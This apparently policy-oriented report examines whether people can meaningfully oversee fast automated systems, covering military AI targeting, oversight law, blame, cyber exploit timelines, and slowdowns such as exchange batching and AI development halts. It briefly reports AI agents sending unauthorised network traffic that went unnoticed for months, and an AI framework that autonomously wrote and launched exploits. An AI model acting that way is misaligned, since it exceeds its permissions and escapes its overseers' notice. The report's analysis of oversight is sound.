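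Suppose the hospital's software proposes a fatal overdose once in a million prescription changes. At 1,000 changes a day, that is about once every two years and nine months. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, staff would have to check every change for more than eight years, and they should expect about three fatal proposals in that time. Checking only a sample can't warn them of this error in time, however they weight the sample.

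When harm is too rare to measure directly, staff can look for near misses. Suppose an overdose reaches a patient only if the software proposes ten times the right dose and the pharmacy's dose limit also fails. If each failure happens once in 1,000 cases and the two are independent, both happen together once in a million, but staff can estimate each rate from a few thousand cases. The combined estimate holds only if the failures are independent. If somebody has recorded an adult's weight for a child, both systems may use the wrong weight and fail together.

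Testers can try the software on as many invented patients as they like. But where even one error would be unacceptable, the hospital still needs to limit the actions the software can take, for example by not letting it change insulin doses.

### Early AI targeting in Somalia

Outsiders usually have to work without the organisation's records. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars study published in November, examined what happened to civilians in Somalia after Maven arrived at a base there in December 2017. Airwars counts deaths mainly from local reports. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures for the two years on either side:

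| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The change from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 could easily be chance, because there were so few strikes in the earlier period.

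Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower down the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have led to more strikes and more deaths without any AI.

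The title of *The Intercept*'s version of the study, Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), is true but makes it easy to blame the software. The article is more careful, acknowledging the other causes and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. It concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm. That is a fair challenge, but because of the same missing records, there is also little evidence that Maven increased harm. To find out, researchers would need to compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules.

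Outside counts are better at establishing that harm happened. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from hundreds of attacks in Somalia over more than a decade, although its internal documents listed reports of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019 alone. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts the number of civilian deaths since 2007 at between 91 and 167. A count of two was hard to believe, even though local reports can be wrong, which is one reason the range is so wide.

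Governments sometimes later accept outside findings about civilian deaths. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes an official report on attacks in Yemen in 2025. Airwars had already documented the campaign strike by strike, but Congress had required the report, so the outside count may not have prompted the admission.

### What the law requires of overseers

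Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the most detailed of the current rules, covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to interpret a system's output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system "in a safe state". For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act also requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs. It doesn't apply to military systems.

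None of these oversight duties is in force yet. A July 2026 amendment moved the start date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* lists 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery.

The article sets no minimum time for a decision, but it requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively" while it is in use. A regulator could reasonably conclude that giving someone two seconds to veto a decision fails that test. A company could reply that it has trained its staff and installed a stop button. Until a court or regulator decides, the company won't know how much time its system must allow.

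The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. These weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot, but senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use.

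Unusually, the directive deals with speed directly. It exempts from senior review certain weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which are close to what this report calls latency and volume shortfalls. Operators must supervise these weapons and be able to stop them before they do unacceptable damage. This implies a time limit, but the directive leaves designers to set it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update because people can't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Software that only recommends targets, as Maven does, falls outside the definition if a person decides to fire.

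In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's conclusion that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop isn't enough for meaningful involvement. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that the system hasn't simply shaped for them. It also recommends an AI bill and an independent oversight body, but none of this is law. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds the condition most relevant to machine speed, which is that reviewers need the power to act on their judgement "within the time available".

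The United Nations has no binding rule on autonomous weapons. More than 100 states wanted one, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating it within a year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, reports that an all-night session ended on 21 November without agreement on that plan. All 128 parties to the relevant convention have to agree, and Russia objected. The parties settled for a mandate to work out an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the United States also opposed a stronger outcome. The mandate calls for more talks, so it doesn't give operators a right to any set amount of time to check a system's decisions. Even a treaty might not cover systems like Maven, because the UN's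 working definition requires one system to both select and strike a target.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it address the time a person has? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Only through the word "effectively" |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Reissued in January 2023 | Partly, since operators must be able to stop some weapons in time |
| UK committee report | Recommendations only | Not in its test of an informed, independent reviewer |
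| UN talks | Further talks, with no binding rule | No |

### The moral crumple zone

A law that names an overseer without giving them time to check decisions can make them a convenient person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

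One of Elish's examples is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. Many early accounts blamed them for the accident, although the designers had designed a misleading light.

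A harder case is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Federal investigators found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before hitting her, less time than a person needs to press a button. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking and cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

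But the driver was partly at fault. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, and that somebody watching the road could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. They also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. An operator can therefore be at fault and still take more than a fair share of the blame.

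Elish's idea is useful for identifying this pattern, but it doesn't provide a way to work out the fair share. That requires an account of who controlled the system.

### Tracking and tracing

The best-known account belongs to the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36. The philosophers gave it two conditions:

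- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Liu and Xu explain that the conditions adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. Under that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own.

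The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 failed the tracking condition. Its commanders had reason to spare a friendly jet, but the software's criteria did not reflect that reason. The crew did not meet the tracing condition because they were poorly trained on false alarms. Whoever chose the criteria and the training is a better candidate for meeting it.

Tracking doesn't require a person to approve each action, so a system could meet the condition while acting in milliseconds. For example, a price band that blocks sales at a penny responds to a reason people had for setting it. An approval button that someone presses after 20 seconds may fail both conditions. Other definitions do include time. Liu and Xu cite one that defines control as the ability to make informed choices "within adequate timeframes".

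The conditions are hard to test because people's reasons conflict. A commander who wants fast strikes and a lawyer who wants careful ones could look at the same system and disagree about whether it tracks the right reasons. Liu and Xu note that meaningful human control still has no agreed definition and that the United States criticises the concept as subjective. Tracing can also fail to identify a responsible person. If neither the designers nor the users understood how the system would behave, no individual fully deserves the blame. The organisation can still owe compensation, and it should have to explain why it deployed such a system.

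### Do oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 such policies. Green argues that the policies depend on people to spot and correct an algorithm's errors, which the evidence suggests they can't do reliably. Because the policies still reassure the public, governments can adopt flawed or controversial algorithms that might otherwise have met more resistance. When something goes wrong, the agency can also blame the human who was supposed to catch it.

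Green proposes putting the burden on the institution instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives could then review the justification and evidence before the agency went ahead.

Naming a responsible person may still create pressure for care, even if that person misses many errors. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, provides some evidence for this. People in a simulated flying task made fewer automation-related errors when they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Crick notes that Rebecca Crootof and colleagues distinguish several roles for a human in the loop, including slowing a process down and being accountable for it. Someone refused a benefit may also need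 a person to appeal to, whether or not that person is good at finding software errors.

Pressure on a person helps only when they can act on it. Fear of punishment wouldn't have let a driver react in 0.2 seconds. A signature doesn't guarantee care either, as Knight Capital's defective certificate showed. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, adds that good oversight depends on relationships between people, such as the professionals who use a system and the developers who can change it. A lone reviewer with no access to the developers may be held responsible for the same fault many times without being able to fix it.

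Green's argument is strongest when there is a latency shortfall, because the overseer can't intervene however much they care. With a volume shortfall, a named person can at least refuse to sign until there are enough reviewers, provided the refusal stops the work. It therefore makes more sense to name as responsible the executive who sets the machine's limits and the number of staff, and has months to think about both, than the reviewer who gets 20 seconds per case.

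## Whether to slow the machine so that people can check it

An executive who sets a machine's limits could make it wait for a person to check each action, which would restore the checks that machine speed removes. But a rival whose machine doesn't wait will act first, and the side that waited may lose a trade, a battle or control of its own network.

### The argument for dropping the check

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, makes a good case that requiring human approval, however sensible it seems, is a handicap against a rival that lets its machines decide. Software can shorten observing and orienting to almost nothing, but if a person still has to decide, the whole cycle runs at that person's pace. The rival can act many times before the person has approved anything.

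According to the article, an approver can't tell whether the machine was right without redoing its work, which uses up the time the machine saved. An organisation that settles for a quick signature still delays the decision and gains very little safety. The evidence on tired and hurried reviewers supports this.

The article doesn't advocate letting machines decide everything, and it recommends treating reversible actions differently from irreversible ones. Its best example is network defence, where mistakes rarely kill anyone and attackers have already automated much of their work.

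### How quickly attackers use a flaw

When a software company announces a flaw and publishes a fix, or patch, attackers try to exploit the flaw before everyone has installed the patch. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI framework called exploit_agent, which Google's researchers found on a server. It compared web applications before and after a patch to look for the flaw, then wrote an attack and launched it. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the whole process without a human in the loop.

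Attackers may not need the patch to find a flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose agents found one from a rough idea of what it was about.

Among flaws with published demonstration attack code, 91% were exploited within 48 hours, and the fastest attack came after 35 minutes. *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports these figures from CrowdStrike, a security company that sells protection against such attacks. The figures don't describe flaws in general, because published code makes a flaw much easier to exploit.

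The best evidence for automatic defence is how quickly attackers now act after a break-in. Some criminals specialise in getting into networks and then hand over access to others, who might install ransomware. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, which is too short for anyone to investigate an alert.

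### Where the Zero Day Clock gets its figures

An article in The Cipher Brief relies on the Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first known exploitation. According to the article, the average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The Clock projects that the average will fall to one minute by 2028.

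Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories* gives Sergej Epp, of the security company Sysdig, as the contact for questions about the data. It also lists dozens of supporters, many of whom work for companies that sell security products. The Clock uses outside data rather than detecting attacks itself. It takes 74% of its exploitation dates from a list kept by VulnCheck, a company that tracks flaws, and most of the rest from VulnCheck's collection of attack code.

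Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* gives the yearly figures as of May 2026. The average leaves out the highest and lowest 5% of cases, except in very small groups.

| Year of the flaw | Exploited flaws counted | Median days to exploitation | Average days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 830 |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 304 |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 127 |
| 2025 | 483 | 0 | 21 |
| 2026 | 44 | 0 | 2.4 |

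The 2026 figure is based on only 44 flaws, so a few new cases could move it across one of the thresholds. The table also covers only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, about 1.5% of the total.

A more serious problem is that the slower exploits of recent flaws haven't happened yet. Suppose attackers take 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 days to exploit a flaw, each equally often. The true average is about 278 days. But for flaws published 120 days ago, the 1,000-day cases are still missing, so the average so far is 37 days. The average appears to have fallen sharply, although attackers are no faster. The Clock acknowledges this bias, but its headline figures don't correct for it.

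jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026), by someone who works on a rival database, adds that the official listing date is often not the date when a flaw became public. The Clock counted 320 flaws from 2024 that attackers had exploited by the day of disclosure, while the rival database had 89.

VulnCheck's own analysis, *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), is much less dramatic. It groups flaws by when evidence of exploitation appeared, so it includes old flaws that attackers have only recently started using. The median time from publication to evidence of exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. The share exploited by the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%, compared with the Clock's 68% for 2026. About 200 flaws were exploited within a month of publication, roughly the same as in VulnCheck's comparison figures for 2024 and 2025.

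VulnCheck's method has the opposite weakness, since a burst of attacks on old flaws would raise the median even if attackers were exploiting new flaws faster. Exploitation is probably speeding up, and the fastest attacks leave defenders only minutes. The forecast of one minute by 2028 is much less well supported, because it extends a curve that exaggerates the fall.

### A game with two sides

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to keep a human check. If only one drops it, that side gains 5 points from being faster and the other loses 5. If both drop it, neither is faster than the other. A side without the check also makes more mistakes and loses either 3 or 8 points as a result. The table gives A's result first.

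| A's choice | B's choice | Result if mistakes cost 3 | Result if mistakes cost 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Drop | Keep | 2, −5 | −3, −5 |
| Keep | Drop | −5, 2 | −5, −3 |
| Drop | Drop | −3, −3 | −8, −8 |

When mistakes carry a penalty of 3, A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by dropping the check whatever B does, getting 2 instead of 0 if B keeps the check and −3 instead of −5 if B drops it. The same is true for B, so both drop the check and get −3, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both kept it.

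When mistakes lower the payoff by 8, A does better by keeping the check whatever B does. A gets 0 instead of −3 if B keeps the check, and −5 instead of −8 if B drops it. In this model, the choice depends only on whether the gain from speed is larger than the loss from the extra mistakes, so a rival's decision to drop the check is not a sufficient reason to do the same.

The table leaves out harm to everyone else. If an army's mistakes mostly kill foreign civilians, its commanders may act as though the harm from a mistake were 3 when the full harm is 8. Compensation and public investigations can bring the two numbers closer together.

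Rivals who meet repeatedly can also escape the dilemma. Suppose mistakes cost 3, and each side keeps the check until it sees the other drop it, then drops its own for good. Cheating gains 2 points a round until the other side notices and loses 3 a round afterwards. If the other side notices after *k* rounds, and each round matters δ times as much as the one before, honesty pays when:

δᵏ ≥ 0.4

An agreement to keep people involved depends heavily on how quickly each side can see the other breaking it. If the other side notices a breach after one round, the next round has to matter at least 40% as much as this one for the agreement to hold. If it takes ten rounds to notice, the next round has to matter at least 91% as much.

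Network defence doesn't fit this game very well, because criminals never had a check to give up and won't sign an agreement. The defender can only choose between the two rows in which B has dropped the check.

### What the extra speed buys

Acting faster helps only if the action is right. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike automatically sent a faulty update to its customers' computers. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then about 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Trying the update on a few machines first would have delayed everyone's protection slightly but would almost certainly have exposed the fault.

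Much of the delay in network defence also comes from steps other than the human check. CyberScoop reports that organisations in a Verizon study took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before. They had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws the US government lists as known to be exploited. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median of 87 days for such flaws. If a person spent a whole day approving a patch, that would be about 2% of the 43 days.

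Patches may spend some of the remaining time waiting for approval, so removing approval could save more than a day. But Verizon's researchers mainly blame the number of flaws. In June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency told federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws quickly and postpone the others (CISA, 2026). Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four of the directive's risk criteria, according to CyberScoop. That deadline is demanding for a large agency, but it leaves time for a person to look at an urgent patch.

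Approving patches faster doesn't help when no patch exists yet. Kutscher reports that in 2025, exploitation began on average an estimated seven days before the patch came out. In that period defenders need to contain the damage, for example by isolating infected computers, and the 22-second handover makes it hard to do this without automation.

### Did speed help in Iran?

The 2026 war against Iran is the largest recent test of whether a faster campaign brings success. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month. Axios reports that by July Cooper was telling Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil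 tankers were getting through the Strait of Hormuz.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. The targeting systems produce as many potential targets as possible, but they don't assess whether hitting those targets will achieve the war's aims. *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* (Turse, 2026) argues that by June none of the president's stated goals had been met, although the administration has repeatedly declared victory.

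The outcome doesn't show that speed was useless, since a slower campaign might have gone worse. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) places this war in a longer line of failures by strategic air power, most of which involved no AI. If bombing alone couldn't have achieved the aims, changing its speed wouldn't have made it succeed.

The campaign had mostly run out of listed targets by July, and the war was still going on in late November, which weakens the claim that there was no time to check. Some targets were mobile, such as missile launchers, and had to be hit quickly, but spending longer on each fixed building would probably have had little downside.

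Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that copies existing procedures can therefore repeat the same errors faster. Lewis thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. That seems right for improving later strikes, but it doesn't help the people already harmed.

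### Slowing everyone at once

If rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma, a rule that slows all of them can leave each one better off. Stock exchanges can impose such a rule because every order passes through their computers.

The American exchange IEX uses a "speed bump", about 38 miles of coiled cable that delays orders by 350 microseconds. The delay gives the exchange time to update certain orders whose prices depend on the wider market before a faster trader exploits an outdated price. Traders can't skip the cable, but they can use another exchange. Regulators can check the delay by comparing the times at which messages enter and leave.

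In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed that exchanges trade in frequent batches. Exchanges now mostly handle orders one at a time. Suppose a firm has offered shares at £10 and news arrives that makes them worth £10.05. The firm tries to cancel its offer while nine equally fast rivals try to accept it. One of the rivals will be first nine times out of ten. Traders therefore spend heavily on being slightly faster, and firms that offer shares charge more to cover their losses.

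With batch trading, the exchange would collect orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. The firm could cancel at any time before the batch closed, and rivals who wanted the shares would have to offer a better price instead of arriving first. Compliance would be easy to check in the exchange's public records, since every trade should fall at the end of a batch.

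The economists' data also suggest that the race achieved little. The economists studied brief price gaps between a futures contract on the S&P 500 and a fund that tracks the same index. The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the typical profit per gap hardly changed. Batches are practical, since Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders every five seconds for years. It switched to continuous trading in 2020, which suggests that exchanges won't necessarily keep batches unless a rule requires them.

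Both measures reduce the reward for being fastest, so a firm loses less money by adding slower checks of its own. Neither gives people time to check a trade. A person needs a quarter of a second to press a button, which is about 700 times as long as the IEX delay.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

No institution can slow all governments down the way an exchange can slow all its traders, so governments have to rely on agreements. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

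Each side should probably keep the check whatever the other does. A country whose submarines can survive a first strike doesn't have to retaliate within minutes, and a mistaken launch could lead to its own destruction. The two governments therefore gave up very little by agreeing to the statement, which may be why they could agree on it.

The US Congress followed in December 2024 with a law making it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Wider international agreement has been harder to reach. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

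Compliance with the Lima statement is very hard to verify. As Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors visit missile sites. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't see from outside whether a person or a program makes a decision, and a government could change the software after they leave. Neither party to the Lima statement is likely to open its command system to the other. The statement also covers only the decision itself, so a president could keep full control of that decision and still have only five minutes to act on a warning that AI had assembled.

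### Fixed halts for AI developers

AI companies describe their position as something like the prisoner's dilemma. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the industry must slow its improvement of the most advanced models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that each company can slow itself but not the others, so a company that pauses alone could fall behind without making the world safer.

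One proposal for AI is modeled partly on stock exchange halts, because exchanges set the threshold while everyone is calm. At first, companies would only publish their building and checking times and state what threshold they would set. A contract or law could later give an outsider the power to stop work when a company crosses that threshold.

Suppose a company produces a new model every four weeks and evaluators need six weeks to check one. After a year, the company has produced 13 models and the evaluators have checked only eight. A fixed halt might forbid the company from starting another model while more than one is waiting to be checked. Outside evaluators working inside the company could see whether it complied, provided they could publish the dates without its permission.

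Checking has no agreed measure comparable to a share price, which everyone can see. A company could shorten its checking time by checking less, or by calling a new model a minor update. It might also rush to start a large training run before a halt, much as traders may rush to sell. Checks can also miss problems for a long time. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July.

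A halt that covers only one company or country doesn't resolve the dilemma either. Publishing the two times is still worthwhile, because it is a small burden on a company and rivals can't agree on a threshold until they know roughly what one another's times are.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) proposes a similar halt for military targeting. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would automatically suspend the system in comparable missions until an independent review had examined the system's data and how people approved the strike. An enemy could try to trigger the rule with false reports, so somebody would have to judge the evidence quickly. But the suspension would disrupt operations less than it might seem, because an army could continue with slower methods.

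### Which decisions should wait

Whether a decision should wait for a human check depends on whether people can reverse it, how far the harm could spread before anyone stops it, and what people would lose by waiting. The loss from waiting is the easiest of these to exaggerate. It is the difference in value between acting now and acting after the check, not the full value of the action.

Suppose a proper check takes 30 minutes both for software that isolates infected laptops, up to 50 at a time, and for a strike on a fixed building that planners listed in advance.

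| | Isolating a laptop | Striking a fixed building |
|---|---|---|
| Can people reverse it? | Yes, with one command | No |
| How far could the harm spread? | To 50 users at most | To everyone in or near the building, and to other targets with the same fault in their records |
| What does waiting 30 minutes cost? | 600 more infected computers, if malware spreads to 20 a minute | Usually very little, because the building stays where it is |

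The system should isolate the laptop without waiting for a person to check the decision. The strike should wait for a check, even if the enemy approves its own strikes in seconds, because the building will still be there afterward. Even if a surprise attack needs hundreds of strikes at once, commanders can check fixed targets before it begins, as they could have at Minab.

Some decisions are both irreversible and urgent, such as whether to shoot down a missile that will hit a ship in 20 seconds. The crew must decide beforehand when the system may fire by itself, and keep those conditions narrow. They might allow automatic fire only at objects flying faster than any airliner can, and switch it off when friendly jets are due back.
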